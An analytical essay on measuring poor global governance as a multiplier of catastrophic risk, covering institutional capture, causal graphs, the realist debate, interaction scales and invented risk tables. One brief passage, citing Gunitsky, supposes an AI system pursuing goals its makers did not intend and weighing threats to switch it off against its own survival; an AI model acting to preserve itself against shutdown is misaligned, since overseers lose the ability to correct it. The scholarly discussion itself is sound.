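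The evidence on the United Nations' own aid is mixed. The often-quoted average increase of 8% is smaller than its margin of error, so the true increase could easily be zero. In the busiest years, however, the increase was 53%, and the evidence for it is much clearer. Most of the effect seems to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. This suggests that a state can capture part of one institution to gain votes in another.

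In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) looked for the same pattern at the World Bank, where the United States is the largest shareholder. Using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, they found that countries received more projects while they were on the Security Council, though their loans were no larger. These studies measured money and projects, so they do not show whether the favours changed any votes or how much harm the favours did. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that political influence made World Bank projects worse only where the recipient's economy was already vulnerable.

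*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election, so money may help decide who gets a seat. This need not be corrupt, since the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to consider what candidates have contributed to the organisation's purposes. A link between money and votes is therefore weak evidence of capture unless the timing also fits.

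A whole bloc can also use an institution for its own ends. In a 2025 book, the political scientist Maria Debre studied what she calls dictators' clubs, regional organisations whose members are mostly authoritarian. According to a review by a CIA analyst in Studies in Intelligence (2025), she used data on 72 regional organisations and 119 autocratic regimes between 1945 and 2020. She found that autocracies were less likely to give way to democracy if the other members of their organisations were more autocratic, but just as likely to give way to another autocracy.

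In *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, an interview about the book, Debre (2025) said that membership of a highly autocratic club raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. This presumably means that the risk of democratisation falls to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be. Most autocracies already survive most years, so their chance of surviving any given year cannot rise sixfold.

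Debre describes several ways in which the clubs help. The Gulf Cooperation Council sent money and troops to Bahrain during the 2011 protests. The Southern African Development Community blocked publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe's 2008 election, and dismantled its human rights court after the court ruled against Robert Mugabe's government.

The statistical pattern is better supported than the explanation for it. The reviewer points out that a single friendly country could often have given the same help, so it is unclear how much the organisation adds. Autocracies also tend to join organisations with other autocracies, as Debre acknowledges, and those that do may already have been more secure.

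Some of these organisations may not be captured. Authoritarian governments founded many of them to protect national sovereignty, so an organisation that shields a member from outside criticism may be working as its founders intended. In that case it should be classed as a strong institution with a harmful policy. The Southern African case looks more like capture, because the member governments set up a human rights court and then got rid of it when it carried out its mandate.

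A dictators' club can still do useful work, and Debre mentions humanitarian relief and access to vaccines. An assessor should therefore record capture separately for each function, next to the score for how well the institution performs it. The record also needs regular updating, because an institution can come to serve different interests while its charter stays the same. Debre and Sommerer report in *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* that autocratic clubs have returned in Southeast Asia and southern Africa as governments there changed.

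### Circular definitions

If every large outbreak counts as proof of poor governance, then by definition no large outbreak can happen under good governance, and no evidence could count against the claim that poor governance causes epidemics. An assessor would be reasoning in a circle, for example, if they called the international alert system poor because Ebola spread unnoticed around Mongbwalu for months, and then concluded from this that poor governance causes epidemics.

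Careful researchers can make this mistake. Rhodes and Kemp treat the rising share of wealth held by the richest 1% as a sign that the international rules on tax and inequality are ineffective. They may well be right, but the share could have risen even faster without those rules. Gray's 2018 categories would cause a similar problem if someone used them to test whether weak trade organisations reduce trade, because low trade is part of what makes an organisation a zombie. Gray avoided this by testing whether organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had more independence, which she measured by powers such as amending or vetoing proposals.

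The absence of a catastrophe does not prove that governance is good. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the world may have been lucky.

The remedy is to score institutions before the outcome is known. An assessor should write down the scoring rule, date the evidence, publish the scores and not change them afterwards. The scores for the Biological Weapons Convention above describe 2019, so they could help test a claim about biological attacks after that year but not earlier ones. The Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, meets this standard for Covid-19 because its first edition came out in 2019.

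Assessors will also want to use past cases rather than wait for new catastrophes to provide data. They can use only documents written before each event, and have the scoring done by people who do not know how the case ended. Such scorers can be found for an obscure outbreak in the 1970s, but not for the COVID-19 pandemic, because everyone knows what happened.

Another difficulty is that emergency response is hard to judge without an emergency. Drills and smaller crises help, as long as the assessor uses them to predict something that has not happened yet. For example, WHO declared an emergency two days after the laboratory identified the Ebola virus in May 2026. An assessor can count that declaration towards WHO's score for the next pandemic, but not also as evidence that the score predicts how well WHO responds.

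## Drawing governance into a causal graph

The Biological Weapons Convention scored 0 for verification. That score alone is not enough to estimate how much safer inspectors would make the world, because the answer depends on what verification affects and why states left it out of the treaty. A causal graph is a way to write down claims about both so that other people can check them.

### How to read a causal graph

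Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2000) set out rules for reasoning with these graphs. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, such as the date of an outbreak's first alert. An arrow from one variable to another means changing the first could change the second even if every other variable in the graph stayed the same. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim, because it means such a change would not affect the second variable. The arrows may not form a loop.

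In the Congolese Ebola outbreak, better disease surveillance would have led to an earlier alert, and an earlier alert would probably have kept the outbreak smaller:

surveillance → date of alert → size of outbreak

The date of the alert is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. An assessor who compared only outbreaks with the same alert date would find that surveillance made no difference, because in this graph surveillance works only by changing that date.

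A common cause makes two variables move together by influencing both. Trade and travel may be a common cause of international institutions and pandemics. The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, which helps diseases to spread, as Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues note in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025). More trade and travel also give governments more reasons to create international institutions. Institutions and pandemic risk could therefore grow together even if the institutions were reducing the risk, and someone who looked only at the two trends might conclude that the institutions were useless. Comparing periods or regions with similar amounts of trade and travel would remove this error.

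A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Suppose that an outbreak can grow large because the virus is very contagious or because the alert comes late, and that these two causes are unrelated. Among large outbreaks, late alerts will still tend to go with less contagious viruses, since those viruses would rarely have spread so far without a late alert. Late alerts will therefore look less harmful than they are. Histories of disasters are prone to this error because they leave out the outbreaks that someone stopped early.

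To estimate the total effect of governance, an assessor should control for common causes but not for mediators or colliders. The assessor cannot tell from the data which of these a variable is, so it is best to draw the graph before running any comparison.

Pearl also distinguished seeing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which deletes every arrow pointing into it in the graph and leaves the other arrows in place. Pearl writes this as do(x). The chance of a storm is high given a low reading, but given do(low reading) it is the same as on any other day.

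Treaties raise the same issue. A weapons treaty without inspections is a bad sign partly because it suggests that some members have something to hide. Adding inspectors would not change what those members want, at least at first, so it might reduce the danger by less than a comparison of inspected and uninspected treaties would imply.

An intervention also has to be specific. Hiring more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention is a different intervention from persuading its members to accept inspections.

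### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection against catastrophe into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience helps people to survive if it does. These layers correspond to a chain of events:

onset of a hazard → global spread → final harm

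The next step is to add global governance, with an arrow to each event that international institutions could influence. The arrows differ from one hazard to another, as these examples show:

| Governance affects | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Supervolcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses | Arms-control treaties and hotlines | No arrow |
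| Global spread | Outbreak alerts and vaccine sharing | Mediation to stop a limited exchange from growing | Backups for ports and cables near volcanoes |
| Final harm | Keeping food and medicine moving between countries | Food aid if smoke cools the climate | Food aid if the eruption cools the climate |

Anyone who believes that poor governance makes every catastrophe worse has to say that, for volcanoes, it does so entirely through the later steps.

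An institution's functions also belong at different points in this graph. Verification and enforcement mostly affect onset, whereas emergency response affects spread and final harm, so a serious estimate needs a separate node for each function.

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe several mechanisms that could explain these arrows. States and companies create hazards such as nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions partly because institutions have not removed the incentives to do so. Partly for the same reason, they create weaknesses that make a hazard more damaging, as when companies cut reserves and backups to save money. People's reactions to the harm can also increase it. When food prices jump, for example, governments often restrict exports, which usually raises prices further. An agreement to keep exports flowing would help at this final step.

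These mechanisms are plausible, but we cannot tell from them how strong the arrows are. Arnscheidt and colleagues also warn that any system created to govern a complex world becomes part of its complexity and could make things worse. An arrow from governance to spread could also represent an institution that speeds up the spread, for example by reassuring everyone too early.

### The arrow straight to catastrophe

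The standalone framing has a much simpler graph:

poor global governance → catastrophe

This arrow bypasses every hazard on the assessor's list. A permanent world dictatorship is the clearest example.

Whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Suppose that states begin solar geoengineering by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and that the organisation in charge collapses. If the spraying stops suddenly, the planet warms very quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Arnscheidt and colleagues use it as an example of latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. In a graph with no node for sudden warming, an arrow runs directly from the organisation's collapse to catastrophe. If the graph includes that node, the collapse leads to catastrophe through a hazard, the sudden warming.

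Governance may well have both a direct arrow to catastrophe and indirect paths through the hazards. The total effect is the change in risk when someone intervenes on governance and lets everything downstream change too. The direct effect is the change that remains when they also hold the hazards fixed.

To avoid double counting, an assessor who already has estimates for the hazards should add only the direct effect of poor governance, which may be very small.

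### What the arrows leave out

Two heaters can both warm a room, and each adds about the same number of degrees whether or not the other is on. A match and oxygen can both contribute to a fire, but neither will start one without the other. The graphs have exactly the same shape:

heater A → temperature ← heater B

match → fire ← oxygen

An ordinary causal graph cannot show whether one cause multiplies the effect of another. That information is in the equations behind it. In Pearl's method, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables with arrows into it and any influences left out of the graph. If H is the size of a hazard and G is how poor governance is, the harm might be H + G or H × G. Both equations produce the same arrows from H and G to harm, so telling them apart takes a separate test.

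The three layers do involve multiplication, but of a different kind. If a catastrophe has to pass through all three steps, its probability is

P(onset) × P(global spread, given onset) × P(severe final harm, given global spread)

This formula holds for any event with three necessary steps, so it is not evidence that better governance would halve the probability of any of them. If a reform did halve all three probabilities, the total would fall to an eighth, so a reform that helps at every step could reduce the total by more than its effect on any one step suggests.

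### Crises that weaken institutions

Crises can also damage the institutions that are supposed to prevent the next one, as in the loop that the World Economic Forum described in trade. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, but it can repeat the variables at successive times:

governance in 2026 → crisis in 2028 → governance in 2030 → crisis in 2032

The graph should also have an arrow from governance in 2026 to governance in 2030, because institutions change slowly. The dates help to prevent the common mistake of using an institution's weakness after a crisis to explain that crisis. An institution might be weak in 2030 because of the crisis in 2028.

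The periods have to be short enough for a cause and its effect to fall into different ones. Yearly periods are probably fine for treaties, which take years to negotiate, but they are too long for an outbreak, where case numbers and the response to them affect each other every week.

Researchers who study linked crises usually keep the loops and put a sign on each arrow. In Arnscheidt and colleagues' diagrams, a plus means two variables change in the same direction, and a minus means they change in opposite directions. Two pluses make a destabilising loop, which amplifies a change. A plus and a minus make a stabilising loop, which dampens it.

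If poor governance leads to more crises and crises make governance worse, the loop is destabilising. But a crisis can also lead governments to build stronger institutions, as the Second World War led to the United Nations. Both effects probably occur, and the sign of the arrow from crises to governance may depend on who is still willing to cooperate after the crisis.

Michael Lawrence and colleagues propose a related model in *Global polycrisis* (2024), which is about the "causal entanglement" of global crises. As Arnscheidt and colleagues describe it, slow stresses destabilise a system, a trigger then pushes it away from its usual state, and a crisis occurs when it is about to leave that state for good. In 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The ship was the trigger, and the world's dependence on one canal would count as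 a stress. Weak governance also fits best as a stress, which puts this model close to the multiplier framing.

System diagrams help assessors find connections they have overlooked. They are less useful for estimating what a reform would do, because a box such as "vulnerabilities" combines many variables that nobody can set all at once. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete causal model, and that talk of a "global system" can obscure the particular states and companies that create the risk.

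They could also fairly object to small causal graphs, because they think the world is too complex for anyone to know all its connections and so expect surprises. A graph with five nodes does leave out a great deal. Most omissions do not bias an estimate of governance's effect, but leaving out a common cause of governance and catastrophe could make the estimate badly wrong.

### The realist objection

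Rivalry between great powers is the most likely candidate for such a common cause. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the classic case in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), when Western governments hoped that such institutions would keep the peace after the Cold War. He argued from realism, a theory in which states compete for power because no authority stands above them.

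He assumes that states want to survive, that they all have some ability to attack one another, and that they can never be certain what the others intend. States therefore have good reason, he argues, to fear each other and to seek more power than their rivals. They sometimes cooperate, but each worries that its partners will cheat or gain more than it does. Powerful states write the rules of institutions to suit themselves, so in his view institutions are "basically a reflection of the distribution of power in the world" and have "no independent effect on state behavior".

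In a causal graph, this view has two arrows:

weak institutions ← great-power rivalry → war

In Mearsheimer's view, the graph has no arrow from institutions to war. Weak institutions would still be a warning sign, but strengthening them would not make war less likely. His main example is NATO. He accepts that it helped to prevent a third world war, but he thinks it was the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union that kept Europe stable, and that NATO was an American tool for managing that balance.

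Mearsheimer is not entirely consistent, however. He also calls institutions "merely an intervening variable" between the balance of power and war, which would make them a mediator:

balance of power → institutions → war

Here the arrow from institutions to war remains, so an intervention on institutions would change the risk of war. A realist could reply that no such intervention is possible, because powerful states would undo any reform they disliked. That may often be true, but it is an objection to spending money on reform, not evidence that institutions have no effect.

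Powerful states would also seem to have little reason to shape institutions that do nothing. Mearsheimer says they shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power, which presumably requires the institutions to have some influence. Elsewhere he allows that institutions matter "on the margins". Even a marginal reduction in the risk of nuclear war could be very valuable.

### The case for keeping the arrow

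Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, agree that states create institutions out of self-interest and that power shapes the result. But they argue that institutions still matter after controlling for power and interests, which means comparing cases where those are similar. This is the right test for a common cause, because if rivalry were the only link between institutions and war, the two would be unrelated among cases with the same level of rivalry.

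On one view, institutions work largely by providing information. A state that knows little about its rivals has to plan for the worst, while one that can check their military spending may be able to relax a little. Institutions can also make promises more credible and help governments settle on one of several possible agreements.

Keohane and Martin's most convincing evidence concerns oil pollution. Ronald Mitchell found that compliance with international rules depended on how the rules were designed, and that rules about the kinds of tanks ships could use had a dramatic effect on deliberate dumping. Keohane and Martin report that he controlled for other plausible explanations or found them absent. The balance of power does not easily explain this result. But dumping oil hardly threatens a state's survival, so a realist could accept the finding and still doubt that institutions prevent wars.

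Martin's own research on economic sanctions, which is closer to security, found that states cooperated more when an international organisation was involved. During the Falklands War in 1982, members of the European Community backed Britain's sanctions on Argentina partly because the Community linked the issue to its budget. The United States waited until the fighting had begun. The budget link is good evidence of a mechanism by which organisations increase cooperation. The American delay is less informative, since the United States had its own relations with Latin America to consider.

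The history of NATO also counts against the simplest realist graph. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that the alliance might disintegrate without a Soviet threat, but by 1995 it was taking steps to expand. Institutions evidently do not follow every change in power, at least not quickly. But they can survive without being effective, as Gray's zombie trade organisations showed.

Keohane and Martin admit that institutions rarely, if ever, vary while the rest of the world stays the same. They suggest looking for times when power or interests changed quickly while institutions did not, or for regions that faced similar changes with different institutions.

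Ruggie (1995), another critic of Mearsheimer, gives a reason to think such comparisons are possible. He points out that American policymakers had institutional aims of their own after the Second World War, and that realists opposed them over the United Nations, NATO and European unification. If those arguments could have gone either way, something besides power has an arrow into governance. This does not prove that the institutions worked, but if power completely determined institutions, there would be no cases with equal power and different institutions to compare.

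Controlling for interests can also hide some of an institution's effect. Many institutionalists believe that institutions change what states want. If they do, interests are partly a mediator, and comparing only states with the same interests leaves out the part of the effect that works through interests. A researcher can reduce this problem by controlling instead for the interests that states had before they set up the institution.

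The graph that best fits this debate has arrows from rivalry to both governance and catastrophe, and keeps an arrow from governance to catastrophe. That last arrow is well supported for problems like pollution but much less certain for war. Keohane and Martin say institutions have an "interactive effect", because their impact depends on power and interests. Rivalry might therefore change both how strong an institution is and how much good it can do, but the graph would show only its effect on strength.

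### When everyone's survival is at stake

Most of this debate was about ordinary wars and trade. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked whether threats to all of humanity are different. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his doctoral dissertation, in which he tried to explain why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against such threats. His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

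Sears concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. Governments can agree when they see a technology as a danger to humanity, but they put their own power first when they see it mainly as something a rival could use against them. The distribution of power, domestic interest groups and the beliefs of political leaders all affect which view prevails.

These three cases are good evidence for an arrow from rivalry to governance, although they are too few to measure its strength. They do not support removing the arrow from governance to catastrophe, because the failure to act would hardly matter if collective action could not have reduced the danger.

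His cases also suggest that rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on atomic energy in 1946, but they accepted a ban on biological weapons in 1972, while still rivals. A realist might answer that they agreed to the ban because nobody could check compliance. Rivalry may therefore affect verification much more than it affects rules, which is another reason to give each function its own node.

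If Sears is right, reformers have to decide which variable to act on. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) builds on Sears's work and calls for better relations between the great powers, which would reduce rivalry and could lower several risks at once. *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (Kahler, 2026) argues that alternatives to the major powers must play a larger role, whether the aim is to preserve the existing order, reform it or replace it. In the graph, that would strengthen a different arrow into governance. This approach seems more promising for outbreak alerts, which many countries can support, than for nuclear arsenals, which only nine states have.

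Seva Gunitsky, who served on Sears's dissertation committee, explains in *We're all going to die?* (2026) what Sears called survival interdependence, in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognise it. This would give states the kind of common interest that Keohane and Martin consider necessary for cooperation, but a shared interest will not change policy much if leaders fail to notice it.

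Gunitsky doubts that theories of nuclear deterrence apply directly to AI. Deterrence between states works because each could destroy the other's cities and people. An AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend has no territory or population to lose, and a threat to switch it off deters it only if it anticipates the punishment and values its own survival.

He finds a better comparison in how governments relate to their armies, since an army powerful enough to be useful to its government is also powerful enough to be dangerous to it. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the chain of command, which protects the ruler but weakens the army against foreign enemies. If the comparison holds, rivalry could discourage states from restraining their AI systems, for fear of falling behind. The graph would then need an arrow from rivalry to the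 onset of a hazard, without passing through international institutions. An assessor who left that arrow out would attribute too much of the danger to poor governance.

Gunitsky also objects to treating estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity like lottery odds. There are no past cases from which to calculate that chance, so the percentages express how confident someone is. An assessor can draw a causal graph without probabilities, but needs them to work out whether governance multiplies a risk. For the hazards that could kill the most people, many of those probabilities will also have to be judgements.

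## Testing whether governance multiplies other risks

If poor governance multiplies a risk, it adds no harm when the hazard is absent, and the harm it adds doubles when the hazard doubles. An additive factor, by contrast, adds the same amount of risk however large the hazard is.

Pandemics could involve both kinds of factor. Suppose that ten dangerous viruses jump from animals to people each decade, and that each has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, or 2% if international alerts are slow. Suppose also that lax safety rules at laboratories would let other viruses escape and cause an average of 0.1 pandemics a decade. The expected number of pandemics per decade is then:

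| Viruses that jump to people | Good governance | Slow alerts | Lax laboratory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Slow alerts multiply the risk, while lax laboratory rules add to it. Both can raise it by the same amount when ten viruses emerge in a decade, so an assessor needs to compare at least two rates of emergence to tell them apart.

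Whether governance counts as a multiplier also depends on which hazards are listed. If laboratory escapes were listed as a separate hazard, lax rules would multiply that risk, so anyone who calls governance a multiplier has to say which hazard it multiplies.

### Adding and multiplying

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades under the name of interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data on the risk of lung cancer:

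| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Smoking alone adds 0.84 percentage points to the risk, and asbestos alone adds 0.56. If these effects were additive, people with both exposures would have a risk of 1.51%. Their actual risk is 4.50%, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale.

The interaction between smoking and asbestos is negative on the multiplicative scale. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. People exposed to both have 41 times the risk of people exposed to neither, rather than the roughly 53 times expected if the effects multiplied. Smoking still multiplies the risk among people exposed to asbestos, but by less than among other people.

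Two causes can also interact on one scale and not on the other. Suppose the risk is 2% with neither cause, 4% with the first alone and 5% with the second alone. The first cause then doubles the risk, and the second multiplies it by 2.5. If the risk with both is 10%, or five times the baseline, the effects multiply exactly and there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. There is still an interaction on the additive scale, because adding the two increases to the baseline would give only 7%. If the risk with both were 7%, there would be an interaction on the multiplicative scale but not on the additive one.

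VanderWeele and Knol point out that when two causes both have some effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, additive or multiplicative. A claim that governance "interacts" with a hazard therefore means little more than that both matter, unless it names the scale. A perfect multiplier shows no interaction on the multiplicative scale, so a researcher who works with ratios and reports "no interaction" may have found the result we would expect if governance multiplies the risk.

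The additive scale is usually better for decisions because it shows how many people are affected. Asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by 4.7 for smokers, but removing it from a smoker's home lowers the risk by 3.55 percentage points, compared with only 0.56 for a non-smoker's home. Similarly, an assessor who looked for the hazard that poor governance multiplies most could pick one so rare that the multiplication adds little risk.

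Multiplying probabilities also fails when they are large, since doubling a 60% risk would give 120%. One solution is to multiply the odds instead. A 60% risk has odds of 3 to 2, which double to 3 to 1, or 75%. For rare events, the two methods give almost the same answer.

### What a test would need

Testing whether governance multiplies other risks requires the same four cells as the lung cancer table. For outbreak alerts, a researcher would compare more and less contagious diseases under good and poor alert systems. The researcher would score the systems beforehand and control for causes that poor alert systems and outbreaks may share, such as rivalry or poverty. There might be enough small outbreaks for this test, but there are too few nuclear wars and AI catastrophes, so the multipliers in most assessments are assumptions.

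Even good data would leave the mechanism uncertain. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a group of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two causes, and the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Each cause alone makes half the group ill, and the two together make everyone ill. The effects appear to add up, even though the second person needed both causes. They also mention the objection that ordinary-sized studies are often too small to show whether effects depart from addition. This problem is worse for global governance, because researchers have only one WHO to study at a time.

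### An invented example with three hazards

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are the chances of three catastrophes over the next hundred years, first with sound international institutions and then with poor governance:

| Hazard | Sound institutions | Multiplier | Poor governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 2 | 8% |
| Pandemic | 3% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| AI catastrophe | 8% | 1.5 | 12% |
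| At least one of these | 14.3% | | 22.7% |

The last row assumes that the hazards are independent, so that one of them happening makes the others no more or less likely. To get the total, the assessor multiplies the chances of avoiding each hazard and subtracts the result from 1:

Sound institutions: 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.92) = 14.3%

Poor governance: 1 − (0.92 × 0.955 × 0.88) = 22.7%

Poor governance raises the total risk by 8.35 percentage points. Nuclear war has the largest multiplier, but poor governance adds four percentage points to the risk from AI as well, because the AI risk was larger to begin with.

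Now suppose that the assessor thinks governance deserves an entry of its own, and adds "governance failure, 8.35%" to the right-hand column. The total becomes

1 − (0.92 × 0.955 × 0.88 × 0.9165) = 29.1%

This is double counting, because every catastrophe in the new entry is a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe that the list already includes. No assumption about how the hazards are related could justify the higher figure. The total is highest if no two of them ever happen in the same century, and even then it is only the sum of the three risks, 24.5%.

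The assessor can give governance its own line by listing the three hazards at their levels under sound institutions. That line must then be 9.8% for the total to reach 22.7%. It is larger than 8.35% because some of the catastrophes that poor governance causes would happen in centuries that had another catastrophe anyway. This method is correct but confusing, because it lists nuclear war at 4% when the assessor believes the risk is 8%.

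The mistake is harder to notice in a real assessment, because assessors rarely state what quality of institutions they assumed. A separate entry for governance should include only its direct effect, and none of the 8.35 points come from that effect.

### Shares of blame

Risk can't always be divided into a share due to governance and a share due to the hazards, because the shares can add up to more than the total, as they did for the Ebola deaths in Congo. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with invented figures for head and neck cancer. Each year, the cancer occurs in 1 in 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 in 100,000 who only drink, 4 in 100,000 who only smoke, and 12 in 100,000 who do both. Without smoking, the last group would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of them. Without alcohol, it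 would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%.

The shares come to 142%. With more causes the sum could rise further, and it has no upper limit.

In real disputes, scientists have overlooked that one case can have several causes. In the 1970s a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases, so too few were left to blame on work. Rothman and Greenland think this argument fails, whatever the true figure, because smoking and a workplace exposure can both contribute to the same case. It would be the same error to argue that conflict and poverty explain most of Congo's Ebola deaths, so international institutions can account for only a few.

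The apparent importance of a cause also depends on what varies among the cases being compared. Some chickens develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will attribute yellow legs to genes, while one who gives different feed to a single susceptible breed will attribute them to the corn. Similarly, researchers who compare countries facing the same virus will tend to blame the countries' institutions, while those who compare several viruses under one alert system will tend to blame the virus.

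*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes one way to make the shares sum to 100%, which is to give a weight to each combination of causes instead of to each cause. The invented example can be split similarly. Of the 22.7% total, 14.3 percentage points would remain with sound institutions, and the other 8.35 require both a hazard and poor governance. These two parts do not overlap, provided that poor governance never prevents a catastrophe. But the 8.35 points are equally attributable to the hazards and to governance, and no further calculation will divide them between the two.

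### Ord's measure

Ord's measure avoids the problem of shares, because it asks only how much total risk would fall if a hazard or risk factor went away. For a variable with several levels, such as governance, this becomes the difference in total risk between its worst and best levels. Starting from poor governance in the invented example, total risk would fall by these amounts:

| What changes | Fall in total risk |
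|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 10.5 points |
| Sound institutions | 8.4 points |
| No nuclear war | 6.7 points |
| No pandemic | 3.6 points |

Governance ranks second, although poor governance alone kills nobody in the example. The four figures add up to more than the total risk because they overlap. If the risk from AI were already gone, moving to sound institutions would reduce risk by only 5.3 points.

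As with the Lancet Commission's best and worst futures, the result depends on how far apart the two levels of governance are. Comparing a world with no treaties to one with a perfect UN would make governance look enormously important, but no reform could produce that much change. Today's institutions presumably lie somewhere between the extremes. If the risk under them were halfway between the risks at the extremes, improving them could remove about four points and letting them decay could add about four.

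The baseline risk can also change. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that war between great powers in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable", but he later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to conflict. If so, ruling out such a war would remove more risk now than when he made his estimate.

The measure depends on the accuracy of the two totals that go into it. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four readers of the book, objects that nobody has shown forecasts to be useful more than about five years ahead, and that forecasters of unprecedented events get almost no feedback. The four could not agree on whether rough probabilities are better than none. Their objection is stronger for governance, because its effect depends on the multipliers as well as on the size of each hazard. If the risk from AI in the example were half as large and the multipliers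 stayed the same, the effect of governance would fall from 8.4 points to 6.8.

### Why uncertainty makes the hazards correlated

The example so far assumes that the assessor knows how good governance will be. If the assessor instead considers sound institutions and poor governance equally likely, the chance of nuclear war is 6%, halfway between 4% and 8%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%.

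Poor governance makes nuclear war twice as likely in this example, so an outbreak of war would be evidence of poor governance. The assessor would raise the probability of poor governance from 50% to 67%, and therefore the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 10.7%, even though the war itself has no effect on AI in the example. The two hazards are independent at each level of governance but correlated when the level is unknown.

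The correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe only slightly, from 18.6% under independence to 18.5%. It raises the chance of all three in the same century by 17%, but to less than 0.03%. Correlation therefore matters most to people who plan for several disasters at once. Larger multipliers would make it stronger.

With the same figures, learning that governance is poor raises the chance of war by a third, from 6% to 8%, and learning that a war has broken out raises the chance of poor governance by a third, from 50% to 67%. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post about existential risks, uses this symmetry to question whether risks and risk factors differ in any meaningful way. A causal graph can distinguish them, although probabilities alone cannot. In the example, better institutions would make war less likely, but preventing a war by some other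 means would leave institutions as they were.

Real hazards may be linked in other ways too, and Ord expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on his book, describes his recommendation to calculate the total risk three times, treating the risks as independent, as correlated as possible, and as anti-correlated as possible. With poor governance, the totals in the example are 22.7%, 12% and 24.5% respectively. The total is 12% when nuclear wars and pandemics happen only in centuries that also have an AI catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war would then not lower the total, so strong correlation can change priorities even when each separate estimate is right.

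### A model of great-power conflict

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) tries to quantify a risk factor. It is a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of research for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. It covers the United States, China, India and Russia, and estimates about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 and about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War.

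The model includes several paths from war to existential catastrophe. In one, nuclear weapons are used and their smoke causes a severe nuclear winter, which poppinfresh thinks has perhaps a 5% chance of following a large exchange. In another, the victor imposes its values on the world forever. The model uses a 1% chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war and a 1% chance that the takeover is permanent, or 1 in 10,000 altogether. If a war occurs, the chance that a weakened humanity succumbs to a second disaster is also about 1 in 10,000.

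The most dangerous path runs through weapons that do not exist yet. It has three steps, with separate estimates for a century with a great-power war and one without:

| Step | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

The total is between 1% and 2% by 2100, and more than 99% of it comes from new weapons. The post describes this as the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war, but some of these disasters could happen without a war, and Ord's measure requires subtracting them. If we take the midpoint of each range and a 60% chance that someone invents the weapons, the risk from new weapons is about 1.9%. Without a great-power war, it would be about 0.8%, so war contributes roughly 1.1 percentage points.

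With the same midpoints, war makes a catastrophe from new weapons nearly five times as likely. War is a true multiplier in the model because it adds no risk if nobody invents the weapons, and twice as much risk if their invention is twice as likely. But that follows from how poppinfresh built the model, as a chain of conditional probabilities, so it is not evidence that war multiplies the risk in reality.

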